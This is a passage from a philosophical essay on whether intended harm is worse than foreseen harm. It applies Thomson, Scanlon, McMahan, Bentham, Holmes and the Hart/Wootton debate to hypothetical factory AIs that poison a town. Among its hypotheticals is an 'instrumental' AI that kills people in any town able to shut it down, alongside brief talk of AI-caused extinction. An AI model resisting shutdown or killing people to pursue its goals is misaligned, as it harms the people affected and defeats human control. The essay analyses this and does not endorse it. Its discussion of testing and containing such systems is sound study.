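The opposing view is that the townspeople have a claim not to be killed, and that the killer's reasons add nothing to that claim. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) gives this view some support. Thomson imagines three threats to your life. A man who hates you drives a truck at you. A second man does the same because someone has drugged him and he has temporarily lost his mind. A third man, whom a villain has pushed off a cliff, is falling towards you and will crush you when he lands.

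Thomson argues that you may kill any of the three to save yourself because each would otherwise violate your right not to be killed. The driver who hates you is much more to blame than the man falling off the cliff, but his hatred isn't needed to explain why you may defend yourself.

Thomson is also sceptical about using intentions to decide what is permissible. In the same article, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Thomson argues that it would be absurd to tell him the answer depends on which building he would be aiming at. In her view, he should look at the war and the people in the town rather than examine his own mind.

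Someone who agrees with Quinn could accept all of this about the right not to be killed, and say that people also have a separate claim not to be used. The question is then how much the second claim adds. Suppose you had to choose between a 10% chance of being murdered and an 11% chance of dying in an accident. It would be strange to choose the accident just to avoid the additional wrong. This suggests that, from the victim's point of view, the additional wrong is minor compared with the death. It doesn't prove that there is no such wrong, because you would also rather have a thief take £10 than lose £11 down a drain, and the theft would still wrong you.

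Philosophers also disagree about whether you can violate someone's rights without being responsible for what you do. Thomson thinks a man who falls on someone through no fault of his own violates that person's rights. Michael Otsuka argues in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994) that he doesn't, any more than a falling stone would. If Thomson is right, an AI system might violate people's rights without being to blame for anything. If Otsuka is right, we would have to decide whether an AI is more like a responsible person or a stone. Unlike a stone, an AI chooses between plans, but that may not be enough to make it responsible.

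### Whether a machine can insult its victims

Jeffrie Murphy argues in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, that we resent injuries partly because they send the message that the wrongdoer counts and we don't. T. M. Scanlon also thinks that an agent's reasons can change the meaning of an act. Gray and Wegner similarly describe intended harm as a way for one mind to communicate malice to another. If a system has no attitudes towards people, it is hard to see how it could send such a message, even if its victims thought they had received one.

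In another of Gray's experiments, 16 people rated identical massages from an electric chair pad. Their average pleasure rating was 4.72 out of 7 when a partner had apparently chosen the massage and 4.44 when a computer had selected it at random. But the computer had no goal, and people might react differently to an AI that had planned what it did to them and could talk to them about it.

Disregard seems to require less than contempt, because it only means failing to take someone into account. That failure isn't enough for an insult, since a landslide takes no one into account and doesn't insult the people it buries. An incidental AI differs from a landslide if it foresaw the townspeople's deaths and gave their lives no weight. Whether that is an insult depends on whether the system could have understood why their lives mattered, and if it couldn't, the case is closer to the landslide.

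Strawson describes an "objective attitude" that we sometimes take towards people whose minds are seriously disturbed. We can manage, treat or fight such a person, and perhaps even negotiate with them, but we don't resent them. If this is the only attitude that makes sense towards an AI, none of the three systems wrongs anybody, and the differences between them matter only for prediction. The townspeople might still have good reason to resent the company that built the factory. If its managers knew that the system gave human lives no weight and switched it on anyway, they showed the kind of disregard that Strawson describes.

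If a machine can insult people, though, hatred may not be the worst insult. In George Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple* (1897), a minister tells his wife that indifference to our fellow creatures is a worse sin than hating them. Someone who hates you at least thinks you matter. The incidental AI kills a whole town for one extra unit of output, and some people might find that more insulting than being killed out of a grudge. Others would find it worse to face an AI that regarded their death as a benefit in itself. Being harvested as raw material is different again, because the AI does value people, but only as it values iron ore.

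There doesn't seem to be a correct way to rank these insults. If there isn't, insult is a poor basis for claiming that the terminal AI's victims are wronged more than everyone else's.

### When nobody survives to resent it

If an AI killed everyone instantly and without warning, nobody would experience being targeted. Each victim would lose the same future whether or not the AI intended to kill them, so any difference in their complaint would have to come from how much they were wronged rather than how much they were harmed.

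People can be wronged without knowing it. In *Death* (1970), Nagel discusses a man whose friends secretly betray him. Nagel finds it more natural to say that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad than to say the reverse. If that is right, the man has a complaint even if he never finds out, and a sleeping victim has one even if they never wake up. Strawson's account doesn't require the victim to feel resentment either, because other people can be indignant on the victim's behalf.

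If everyone died, the wrong would still have happened, but nobody would be left to be indignant on the victims' behalf. There would be no relatives to compensate, no one to receive an apology and no court to hear the case. Deciding who should receive compensation was already a problem in twelfth-century English law when a man with no family was killed.

People alive before an AI system is switched on can still object to the risk. They can demand that a company not switch on a system that might kill them, even if they don't know whether it would kill them as an end, as a means or as a side effect.

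## The argument that intention matters only as a guide to future conduct

When a robber attacks a traveller, everyone else who uses the road has reason to worry that the robber will attack again. Bentham based his account of intention on this kind of worry. In *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act*, a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he divides the harm an act does, or its "mischief", into two parts, and argues that the agent's state of mind affects only one of them.

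### Primary and secondary mischief

Primary mischief falls on identifiable people. The traveller loses money and fears a beating. A creditor who expected repayment from that money goes without it, and so does a son who expected a share.

Secondary mischief falls on the wider public and consists of alarm and danger. Alarm is the pain people feel when they read about the robbery and imagine it happening to them, and danger is the chance that it will. A false report of a robbery can cause alarm when there is no danger, and people can be in danger from a gang they have never heard of. Some of the danger comes from the same robber and some from imitators. Bentham points out that a past robbery can't give anyone else a motive to rob, because its proceeds are no use to them. But it can put the idea into their heads, and if the robber gets away with it, they will fear punishment and disgrace less.

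Suppose a passer-by suffers the same broken leg in each of three cases. In Bentham's first example, a workman shoves a bricklayer, who falls off a house onto the passer-by. People in the street have no reason to fear the bricklayer in future, though they may have reason to fear the workman, so the bricklayer's fall causes no secondary mischief. In the second, a groom gallops round a corner in a busy street and rides the passer-by down. He has done harm through carelessness once and may do it again, so there is some secondary mischief, and more of it the faster he was riding and the fuller the street. In the third, someone breaks the passer-by's leg on purpose, with no mistake about the facts, and Bentham says secondary mischief is then at its highest.

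Bentham also considers mistakes, such as a man shooting someone he takes for an armed burglar. If the man's belief was reasonable, and would have fully justified the shot had it been true, Bentham thinks the shooting causes no secondary mischief. If the belief was rash, the shooting causes some, because a man who jumps to conclusions may do so again.

Danger depends on the agent's real state of mind, which influences what the agent will do, while alarm depends on what people believe that state of mind to be. If the groom secretly meant to run the man down, people in the street are in more danger than they realise, but they will be only as alarmed as a careless rider would make them. Alarm also makes Bentham's position slightly wider than the prediction-only view, because alarm is itself a form of suffering and counts even if the fear turns out to be groundless.

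### Why greed can be more dangerous than malice

If all three factory AIs foresaw the town's deaths, Bentham could tell them apart only by their motives. He thought that no motive is bad in itself, and that even the pleasure a cruel man takes in his enemy's pain is good when considered on its own. A motive is bad only if it tends to have bad effects. So the motive behind a harmful act makes a person more dangerous the more strongly and constantly it pushes them towards similar acts.

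By this standard, greed is usually worse than vengeance. "No man is always in a rage," Bentham writes, but everyone loves money to some degree all the time. A man who attacks an acquaintance in a quarrel may never have another quarrel as violent, and if he does, it will be with only a few people. A man who robs for money will find a reason to rob wherever there are people with money. Bentham suggests this is why the law tends to punish threatening a stranger during a robbery more severely than threatening an acquaintance in the same way out of revenge. He puts the love of ease, the love of life and the fear of pain in the same class as greed.

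Malice need not be the most dangerous motive. Suppose an AI will run factories beside ten towns, one after another. A terminal AI that wanted only the people of the first town dead would kill them and spare the other nine towns. An incidental AI would kill the people of all ten if the dirty method yielded one more unit of output in each. An instrumental AI, whose motive resembles the wish to stay alive, would kill in every town that could shut it down.

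But a terminal AI might want people dead wherever they are, and then it would kill the people in all ten towns too, even if killing them brought no other benefit. Bentham allows for such motives by making an exception for "mere antipathy", a settled dislike that doesn't fade as anger does. He thinks religious fanaticism is more dangerous than ill will, and his example is François Ravaillac, who assassinated Henry IV of France. "Fanaticism never sleeps," he writes, and conscience can't restrain it, because the fanatic believes he is doing right. An AI with a permanent preference for human deaths is more like Ravaillac than like a man in a rage.

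Ravaillac's case also shows why good motives aren't always reassuring. Bentham thinks a good motive that has led to one harmful act may lead to another, though a bad motive is more likely to. An AI that killed the people of a town because it sincerely believed this was for the best would endanger any other town about which it might reach the same conclusion.

Bentham's ranking rests on his general impression that people's anger usually cools while their need for money persists. AI systems may not follow the same pattern. His ranking is therefore less useful here than his method, which is to assess how strong and constant a motive is and how many situations will set it off.

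### When nobody is left to be in danger

Secondary mischief requires survivors. If an AI kills everyone in one town, people in other towns may be alarmed and in danger, and what the AI wanted matters a great deal to them. If it kills everyone on Earth, nobody is left to be alarmed or in danger (except perhaps animals, or other minds that could suffer), so all the mischief is primary. Bentham's account therefore supports the equal-badness view once extinction has happened.

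Before an extinction, the AI's intentions can matter a great deal. Suppose engineers test a system in a simulation and it poisons a simulated town. It has hurt nobody, so there is no primary mischief, but the engineers have learned of a danger to everyone. They would want to know whether it poisoned the town to produce an extra unit of output, to avoid shutdown, or to kill for its own sake, because each motive suggests different circumstances in which it would poison real people.

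### Scanlon on permissibility

As a utilitarian, Bentham was bound to care about intentions mainly for their effects. Scanlon is not a utilitarian, but he reaches a similar conclusion about which acts are permissible. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) separates whether an act is permissible from whether the person decided on it in the right way. He thinks intentions bear directly on how well someone decided, but seldom on whether the act is permissible.

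Suppose you could make money by breaking a promise, and you ask why you shouldn't. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), Scanlon points out that people would reply that you promised, not that you would be aiming at your own profit. If you break the promise anyway, your greed is a flaw in your decision, but the act is wrong because of the promise.

Scanlon uses this distinction against the doctrine of double effect. According to that doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. Its defenders use it to explain why a tactical bomber may destroy a weapons factory although nearby civilians will die, but a terror bomber may not kill the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering.

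Scanlon agrees that bombing the factory can be permissible and that the terror raid is not, but he doesn't think the bombers' intentions explain the difference. He argues that deadly force in war needs a military objective, and that the harm to civilians must be as small as possible and proportionate to that objective. Destroying a weapons factory counts as a military objective but frightening civilians doesn't, so the terror raid is unjustified whatever the pilots intend.

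*Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007) describes a way to test whether a bad intention explains why an act is wrong: replace the intention with negligence and see whether the act is still wrong. Suppose you have good reason to think your neighbour is planning to poison his wife, and he asks you to buy him some poison. It would be wrong to buy it even if you had no wish to hurt her and simply weren't thinking. Wanting her dead would reveal something terrible about you, but it isn't needed to explain why you shouldn't buy the poison.

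Intention can still affect permissibility indirectly, through what Scanlon calls its predictive significance. Once a general has launched a missile, his motives can't change where it lands. But a pilot may find on the way that circumstances have changed, and have to choose between doing more damage to a factory and killing more civilians. His choice may depend on what he thinks the mission is for. An AI that goes on making decisions for years is like the pilot, so its aims are a much better guide to what will happen than those of an AI that, like the missile, could do only one irreversible thing.

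Scanlon also discusses cases of deception. Suppose you tell a close friend your strategy for an election, and she listens without mentioning that she intends to run for the same post. Her intention helps make her silence wrong, but only because you wouldn't have confided in her if you had known. In the 2000 article, Scanlon leaves open whether an intention ever makes an act wrong in a more basic way.

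### Meaning and blame

Scanlon's position differs from the prediction-only view because he thinks intentions also affect an act's meaning, which is its significance for the people involved, given the agent's reasons for doing it. Lillehammer illustrates this with a mafioso who pays for his meal only because he feels like showing off. Paying is permissible, and the restaurant owner gets the money, but the mafioso shows the owner no respect. In another of Scanlon's examples, which Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019) discusses, someone phones an ailing grandfather just to stop their mother nagging. They should still phone him, but because they care about him.

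The meaning of an act can matter even when there is nothing left to predict. Suppose you learn from a dead friend's diary that he visited you in hospital every week only because he hoped to inherit your house. He can't deceive you again, and the visits cheered you up at the time, but you would still think differently about the friendship.

Scanlon sees blame as a response to what a person's action means. To blame someone is to judge that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relationship with you or other people, and to change your own attitude to them because of it. You might stop treating a treacherous colleague as a friend and deal with him only when it suits you both. On this view, you can blame him without punishing him or feeling angry. Blame doesn't require free will either, since you could reasonably end the friendship even if he could never have acted differently.

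Blame does not require free will on Scanlon's account, which makes it easier to blame a machine, but the machine would still need attitudes that could damage a relationship. If a terminal AI had such attitudes, people could have a reason to blame it beyond the risk that it would kill again. The prediction-only view rules out any such reason, so Scanlon's position is broader, even though he gives intention only a small role in whether an act is permissible.

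### McMahan's defence of intention

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the older view that a wrongful intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. He starts with Thomson's view that a pilot needn't examine his own mind before dropping his bombs. McMahan replies that someone who wants to act permissibly usually forms an intention only after working out what is permissible, so there may be nothing to examine yet. But a terror bomber who has already made up his mind can ask whether he may bomb a military target in order to kill the children next door, and McMahan thinks he may not.

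Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to options we can choose between, and that we can't choose what to see as a reason. He imagines a woman who hates a man whose life is in danger. She saves him only because his death would give his heir, her political opponent, more money for a campaign. She can't make herself care about the man, and it is clearly permissible for her to save him, so Scanlon concludes that she may save him for a bad reason.

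McMahan answers that her reason is unattractive but not wrongful. Likewise, it is permissible to refrain from stealing only because you fear prison. He also thinks Scanlon's argument proves too much. A man might easily be able to save a stranger but not care about her and have nothing to gain by saving her. He can't choose to see her need as a reason, and he has no other reason to save her. Scanlon's argument seems to imply that he would do nothing wrong by letting her die.

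In *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, Cavanaugh (2014) objects that we shouldn't adjust moral standards to suit agents who cannot see the right reasons. The incidental AI, whose score gives no weight to human lives, may be such an agent.

McMahan also invents a case to test Scanlon's explanation of the two bombers. An enemy country holds regular referendums on its unjust war, and its government will surrender automatically if support falls below a certain level. A bomber kills enough civilian supporters of the war to bring the vote below that level, without needing to terrify anyone. The tactical bomber kills civilians in the course of gaining a military advantage, which matters only because it helps to win a just war. McMahan argues that if gaining this advantage can justify civilian deaths, it is hard to see why killing that wins the war directly should be any worse. Yet most people would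 think the killing in the referendum case was wrong.

McMahan attributes a related objection to the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Suppose a bomber kills civilians to demoralise enemy soldiers, who then desert in large numbers. Their desertion is a military advantage, so Scanlon's principle seems to permit this form of terrorism.

Scanlon's 2000 article suggests a reply. He considers a rule that doesn't mention intentions: the benefits other people get from somebody's death can't justify killing that person without consent, except in cases such as self-defence. This would rule out both bombings, because in each the benefit comes from the deaths, but it would still allow the tactical raid, where the benefit comes from destroying the factory.

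McMahan would find this unconvincing. Suppose a tactical bomber means only to destroy a factory, but the deaths nearby happen to terrify the enemy into surrendering first. The deaths have caused the victory, but that hardly seems to make the raid wrong. He thinks that whether deaths cause a good result matters only when somebody is using them to achieve it. Scanlon admits that his rule has trouble with a trolley case called Loop. In this case, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track that leads back to them, and only the body of a person on the side track can stop it. Scanlon thinks diverting the trolley is permissible, even though the five benefit from that person's death. McMahan doesn't have this problem, because he thinks diverting it is wrong.

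McMahan also warns that arguments against intention may threaten a distinction that most non-consequentialists want to keep. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that if a raid would be permissible for a tactical bomber, the victims can't object when a terror bomber carries it out, because his intention makes no difference to what happens to them. But suppose an enemy is about to murder a man, and you could prevent it only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. McMahan thinks you may refuse. Now suppose you could shoot the man yourself in a way that preserves his organs, which could save several other people. He will die at the same time either way, so on Kamm's reasoning he seems to have no objection to your shooting him, yet doing so seems wrong.

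Anyone who agrees has accepted that killing can be worse than letting die even when the victim is no worse off, and will find it harder to deny that intention could matter in a similar way. The argument does not work against a consequentialist such as Bentham, who can reject both distinctions.

### Malice for its own sake

The debate about bombers is mostly about harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Lillehammer argues that aiming at harm as an end is a separate issue, which Scanlon's arguments don't settle. Even if terror bombing and tactical bombing were morally equivalent, it wouldn't be absurd to think that a bomber who kills civilians simply to exterminate them does something worse. If Lillehammer is right, the terminal AI could wrong its victims more than either of the others.

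Lillehammer's main example is humiliation. Someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent competition threw you out in disgust. The story is true, and your friends would have found out eventually, but the speaker tells it only to humiliate you. Scanlon could reply that this shows the speaker is a bully who will do it again, or that it is wrong to exploit people's weaknesses. Lillehammer thinks these explanations miss the point, since the aim of humiliating you is part of the act itself.

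That is plausible for humiliation, because the same words, said with a different aim, might have been tactless or even kind. It is less plausible for killing. Poisoning a town is a mass killing whatever the poisoner wants, so the terminal AI's malice might make the act worse, but the act would be wrong without it.

### Possible intentions instead of actual ones

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends double effect by arguing that critics such as Thomson have misunderstood it. On his reading, permissibility depends on whether the type of act has a justification that somebody could act on without intending harm as a means, not on the intentions of the particular person acting. Bombing the weapons factory has such a justification, so even a pilot who hopes to kill civilians may fly the mission. A terror raid doesn't, because the case for it depends on killing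 civilians.

Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, replies that this leads to a contradiction. If an act is permissible because somebody could do it with a good intention, it should also be impermissible because somebody could do it with a bad one. The factory raid would then be both permissible and impermissible. FitzPatrick's defenders could answer that an act needs only one adequate justification. For example, a stuffy room justifies opening a window, even if someone else might open it to annoy a colleague.

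But if FitzPatrick's version succeeds, it no longer supports the claim that an agent's actual intention makes an act wrong. Two pilots who fly the same mission for different reasons both act permissibly, and their reasons matter only for judging the pilots or predicting what they will do.

None of these versions of double effect would excuse the incidental AI, because the good achieved has to be proportionate to the harm, and one extra unit of output isn't proportionate to the death of a town. If machines can act wrongly and all three systems foresaw the deaths, then all three acted wrongly. The remaining disagreement is about whether the terminal or instrumental AI's intention made its act more wrong.

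### What defenders of intention say about prevention

Neither side has a decisive argument about permissibility. *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012) argues that the cases Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon use against intention contain confounding factors, and that intentions can be relevant once these are removed. In *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (2016), Markoč agrees with Scanlon that intentions never bear directly on permissibility, but finds the best-known arguments for this flawed, including those about looking inward and choosing reasons. He thinks the best evidence for his view is that attempts to defend the opposite view fail. McMahan concedes that he might not think to make intention relevant if he were designing morality from scratch, but he keeps it because it explains many firm moral beliefs more simply than Scanlon's separate exceptions do.

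The two sides are closer on preventing harm. McMahan thinks that victims may be wronged more when somebody kills them with a wrongful intention, and that such a killing may itself be a worse event. But he gives these differences very little weight. If he could stop either 100 murders or 101 accidental deaths, and the murderers would be locked up afterwards in any case, he would prevent the accidents. He would make the same choice if the accidents caused 100 deaths and one broken leg.

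He takes a similar view of a commander choosing between two pilots for a justified raid on a military target next to a children's hospital. One has good intentions but will probably miss or be shot down. The other is an excellent pilot who wants to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act wrongly by flying the mission, but that the commander is permitted to send him because he will almost certainly hit the target. If the pilot might have to choose a new target on the way, though, the commander would have a strong reason not to send him.

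## How criminal law uses intent both to blame and to judge danger

Judges consider what an offender intended both to decide how much punishment he deserves and to guess what he will do after his release. The two judgments usually match, since a man who planned a murder seems to deserve a long sentence and also seems unsafe to release. But a man who kills because of a delusion may be blameless and still very dangerous. A woman who murders the husband who beat her for years may be guilty, though she poses no danger to anyone else.

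### How mental state grades a killing

According to Open Casebook, roughly half of US state criminal codes have adopted the four mental states in the *Model Penal Code*. The Code uses them to grade homicide:

| What the killer had in mind | Offence | Ordinary maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose or knowledge | Murder | Life |
| Recklessness showing extreme indifference to human life | Murder | Life |
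| Other recklessness | Manslaughter | 10 years |
| Negligence | Negligent homicide | 5 years |

Suppose four lorry drivers each run over and kill a cyclist. The first wants the cyclist dead. The second only wants to get past, but knows he is certain to hit the cyclist. The third is reading a text message and knows he might hit someone. The fourth has ignored his brakes for years and never thought they might fail. The first two drivers could spend their lives in prison, while the fourth faces five years at most. The usual explanation is that the drivers are not equally to blame.

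These grades don't follow the distinction between terminal, instrumental and incidental harm. Purpose and knowledge lead to the same offence, so if human managers had run the three factories and foreseen the deaths, all three would be murderers. Holmes (1881) describes a similar older law in *The Criminal Law*, the second lecture of *The Common Law*. Under it, shooting a sentry to free a friend was just as much murder as shooting him out of hatred. It was also murder to leave a newborn baby outdoors to die, even for someone who would have been very glad if a stranger had saved it.

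The law sometimes singled out the desire to harm someone for its own sake. Some statutes punished people who "wilfully and maliciously" damaged property. Holmes thought "maliciously" arguably meant wanting to harm the owner as an end, though "malice" in murder law did not have that meaning.

Holmes also doubted that the grades of homicide measure wickedness. He thought the main purpose of punishment was prevention, and that the law grades a killing by how dangerous the act was, given what the killer knew. If someone hits a man with a small stick and unexpectedly kills him, that is manslaughter, but it is murder if the weapon is an iron bar an inch thick. A light blow is also murder if the attacker knows that the victim has a heart condition and that the blow will kill him.

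On this account, the grades already reflect the danger of the act, which is over by the time of the trial, but not the danger that the killer will do something else. Holmes also judged foresight by what a prudent man would have expected, whereas the Code requires actual awareness for everything above negligence. That requirement is easier to explain if the grades are about blame.

### The match and the haystack

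Attempts are a clearer case of using intent to predict. In an example on page 67 of the 1881 edition, Holmes describes a man who lit a match, meaning to set fire to a haystack, and blew it out when he saw that someone was watching. A court held that this was a criminal attempt. (*Commonwealth v. Peaslee*, a Massachusetts decision of 1901, identifies the case as *Regina v. Taylor*.) The man had damaged nothing, so Holmes needed to explain why the law should punish him:

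1. The law generally punishes an act in order to prevent some harm that is likely to follow from it.
2. A lit match does no harm to a haystack unless the man goes on to do something else, such as holding it against the hay.
3. He didn't go on, so the lighting of the match can't by itself show that he would have.
4. His intention is generally the only available evidence that he would have.

Holmes writes that intent matters here because it shows that the act "was likely to be followed by hurtful consequences," not because it shows wickedness.

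Holmes explains theft in the same way. If someone takes your horse for an hour, you lose very little. The law aims to prevent permanent loss, but courts can't wait until you die to confirm that the loss was permanent. So the thief's intent to keep the horse stands in for a loss that hasn't happened yet. Burglary at that time meant breaking into a house at night with intent to commit a felony there. If the burglar had stolen something, prosecutors didn't have to allege that intent. Holmes takes this as evidence for his theory, because once the harmful act has happened, nobody needs intent to predict it.

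One of Holmes's own examples is awkward for the theory. Suppose a man seizes someone's horse and immediately backs it over a precipice. The owner's loss is immediate and permanent, so there is nothing left to predict. Yet Holmes concedes that the man might not be a thief if he was only trying an experiment and hadn't foreseen that the horse would die. Holmes attributes this to the untidy history of theft law, but intent may also be part of what makes something theft.

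The law doesn't punish every step towards a crime. In the haystack case, the judges said that buying a box of matches would not have been enough for an attempt. A man who sets out from Boston to murder someone in Cambridge, finds the drawbridge up and goes home is not guilty of an attempt either. Holmes explains that people often change their minds at that stage, but seldom do after striking the match or aiming the pistol. So an intention is better evidence of what someone will do the closer they are to doing it.

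Holmes thought that courts also consider how serious the harm would be and how much people fear it. Fear is a poor guide to danger. He mentioned a case in which a court convicted a slave of attempted rape for running after a white woman, though the man stopped before reaching her. Holmes suspected that the fears of a slave-owning community influenced the conviction.

Holmes had to rely on intent because nobody could replay the scene at the haystack with the man alone. Engineers could do something like this with an AI system by restoring it to the moment before it lit the match, removing the observer and running the scene 1,000 times. If it burned the hay in 900 runs, they would have a good idea of what it had been about to do, whatever they thought about its intentions. But to guess whether it would also burn down a barn, they would need to know what it was trying to achieve.

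### The actor's disposition

The *Model Penal Code* relies less on the act itself than Holmes did. Under section 5.01, someone is guilty of an attempt if he takes a "substantial step" towards a crime and the step strongly corroborates his criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the victim can be enough. The official commentary explains that this test shifts the emphasis from what the person still had to do to what he had already done, because this shows how firmly disposed he is to commit crimes. The test also lets the police intervene earlier.

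The difference is clearest when the crime was impossible. Suppose a man shoots at a block of wood that he thinks is a person. Holmes was unsure whether to call this attempted murder, since no harm could come of it. Under the Code it is attempted murder, because courts judge the act by the circumstances as the man believed them to be. Someone who shoots at what he thinks is a person will probably also shoot at a real person.

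The Code also gives a defence to people who completely and voluntarily abandon a crime, but not to those who stop because they fear getting caught. The man at the haystack would have no defence, because his stopping shows only that he won't burn hay while someone is watching.

Even so, the Code doesn't punish people for their disposition alone. A diary of murder plans isn't an attempt, however reliably it predicts violence. Attempted murder is one grade lower than murder, although a gunman who misses may be just as dangerous as one who hits. A driver who speeds past a school and narrowly misses a child hasn't attempted murder, because he had no purpose to kill, though he may be more likely to kill someone in the future than a jealous husband whose gun jammed. These rules would be hard to explain if attempts were only about future danger.

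### Whether two uses are enough

Chan and Simester (2011), in *Four Functions of Mens Rea*, argue that blame is only one of the reasons for having mental-state requirements. Predicting danger isn't on their list at all. They think that mens rea can:

1. help to show that the defendant was at fault
2. help to make the act wrong in the first place
3. give people fair warning that they are about to break the law
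4. limit how much the law restricts people's freedom.

Mens rea isn't enough to prove fault, since someone who shoots an attacker in self-defence intends to shoot him. The law also uses intent to judge danger, as when a business owner cuts her prices. If she knows that this may ruin a rival, she has done nothing wrong. If she does it in order to ruin the rival, she has done wrong, even if her ultimate aim is only to make more money. The rival's loss could be the same in both cases, but it is a side effect in the first and a means to her end in the second.

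That distinction does not affect whether a killing is murder, probably because people have a right not to be killed, whereas a business has no right to keep its customers.

Fair warning matters because an ordinary act can cause unexpected harm. If the law required no mental element, you could face a homicide charge for turning on a light in a building where faulty wiring then caused a fatal explosion. The fourth function concerns what people have to give up to stay within the law. English criminal law punishes people who deliberately take risks with other people's property, but not people who are only careless with it. If carelessness were a crime too, everyone would have to be on their guard much more often.

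Holmes's use of intent overlaps with the second function. In Britain it is a crime to buy fertiliser intending to make a terrorist bomb. Chan and Simester think the intention turns an innocent purchase into a wrong, while Holmes would probably say it makes an explosion likely. Suppose the shop secretly sold the buyer sand and he has a week to live. He is hardly a danger to anyone, but many people would still think he has done something wrong.

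Fair warning and freedom are also reasons for mental-state requirements, and they have little to do with blame or prediction. They protect people who might one day end up in court, whether or not those people are dangerous.

### Wootton's proposal

Barbara Wootton, an English social scientist and longtime magistrate, argues in *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963) that courts should exist to prevent harmful acts rather than to punish the wicked. "A man is equally dead and his relatives equally bereaved," she writes, whether someone stabbed him or a drunken or incompetent driver ran him over. If the law aims to reduce deaths, she thinks it is illogical to prohibit only those caused with a guilty mind.

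Wootton thought that mens rea, the accused's mental state, mattered but had "got into the wrong place". In her view, a trial should establish only whether the accused did the forbidden thing. After conviction, the court should consider the person's state of mind to decide how to prevent a repeat. If three drivers had each killed a pedestrian, the court might imprison the one who did it on purpose, order treatment for the one who drinks, and release the third because his freak accident is unlikely to happen again.

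Wootton's main evidence came from driving convictions. In 1961, courts in England and Wales convicted 299 people of causing death by dangerous driving, more than five times as many as they convicted of murder. Few of those drivers had wanted to hurt anybody. She concluded that in a modern society, carelessness and indifference do at least as much damage as deliberate wickedness, and that a law designed to address wickedness is badly suited to preventing that damage.

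This is close to the prediction-only view, since she says that motives should matter "only in so far as they bear upon the probability" of repetition. She allows that a deliberate blow may do more damage than an accidental one because it can also cause psychological injury, but that injury counts as part of the harm.

Wootton also thought that nobody could reliably tell who was responsible for their actions. Matravers and Cocoru, in *Revisiting the Hart/Wootton debate on responsibility*, explain how she used the case of Byrne, who had killed a young woman at a hostel. The court accepted, partly on the evidence of how horrific the killing was, that he had found his impulses difficult or impossible to control. By that reasoning, committing a worse crime gives someone a better excuse. A similar mistake is easy to make about AI. If the only evidence that a system wants people dead is that it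 has killed some, saying that it wants them dead adds nothing to the prediction that it will kill again.

### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart agreed with Wootton that criminal law exists to reduce crime, not to take revenge. But as Matravers and Cocoru explain, he thought the law should pursue this aim only within limits set by fairness. The police might prevent more burglaries if they could torture suspects, but it is consistent to want fewer burglaries and still forbid torture. Similarly, Hart thought the state should punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law.

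Hart gave three reasons for valuing such a rule. People can predict when the state will interfere with them, because they can be fairly confident that they won't commit a robbery this year but not that they won't have an accident. Their own choices help determine what happens to them. And if the state punishes them, they have at least had whatever they broke the law to get. He also warned that under Wootton's system officials could investigate any accidental bump in the street, in case it was a sign of something that needed treatment.

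Attempted crimes are a particular problem for Wootton because, without asking about intent, a court can't tell an arsonist who lights a match beside a haystack from a farmhand who wants to smoke his pipe. She could let the arsonist go, keep intent in the definition of the crime, or allow the state to detain people for being dangerous before they have done anything. Matravers and Cocoru think this objection is serious. Wootton herself had admitted that theft would be hard to define without a mental element.

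Hart made one large concession. He was prepared to leave evidence of mental abnormality until after conviction, because he had so little faith in courtroom arguments about whether a disordered person could have controlled himself. Matravers and Cocoru find this striking because it would let courts convict people who may not have had a fair opportunity to obey the law. Nayfeld, in *The Hart/Wootton Debate*, thinks people declared Hart the winner too quickly. He points out that Wootton's system is in many ways close to the increasingly popular "risk-need-responsivity" model, which fits offenders' treatment to how likely they are to reoffend and why.

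Hart's reply is strongest where a conviction brings prison or disgrace, and weaker where it brings a minor penalty such as a driving course. If Hart is right, the prediction-only view is incomplete, because a person's state of mind matters partly for showing whether they could have avoided breaking the law. That would matter even if they were certain never to break it again. But this doesn't show that intended harm is a greater wrong to the victim. Hart was defending people against the state, and his argument would work just as well if a deliberate killing and a reckless one wronged their victims equally.

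### Whether Hart's reply protects an AI system

Wootton mentions that people once blamed the rock that fell on them or the tree that attracted the lightning. They later came to see the capacity for guilt as distinctively human, and she says they were right to regard this as a great step forward, though in a footnote she leaves room for an argument about the higher animals. Unlike a rock, an AI system can make plans, but Hart's three reasons apply only to someone who has a life to lead and cares what happens in it.

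If an AI has no interests, it can't be unfair to switch it off or retrain it, whether or not it could have done otherwise. There is also no need to wait until it harms somebody. Wootton wouldn't have detained people who had committed no crime, but Matravers and Cocoru report that in her later work her reasons seem to have been mainly practical: detaining them would create an impossible amount of work, and a crime is the best evidence that someone needs dealing with. Both reasons are weaker for a machine that engineers can test in a simulation. Hart's argument would still protect the managers and engineers, who have lives to plan and need to know what could make them criminals.

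Suppose, on the other hand, that AI systems had moral claims of their own. A factory AI whose score gives no weight to human lives may never have been able to take them into account. Hart's principle would then count against punishing it, but people could still contain it, as they can quarantine a traveller who has caught a dangerous disease through no fault of his own. They would owe the system some of what they owe the traveller, such as good evidence that it is dangerous, the least burdensome measure that will work, and regular reviews of whether that measure is still necessary. A system that could follow rules would also have a claim to know them in advance. Retraining would need particular caution, because replacing everything a system cares about might be worse for it than confinement.

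### Confinement without guilt

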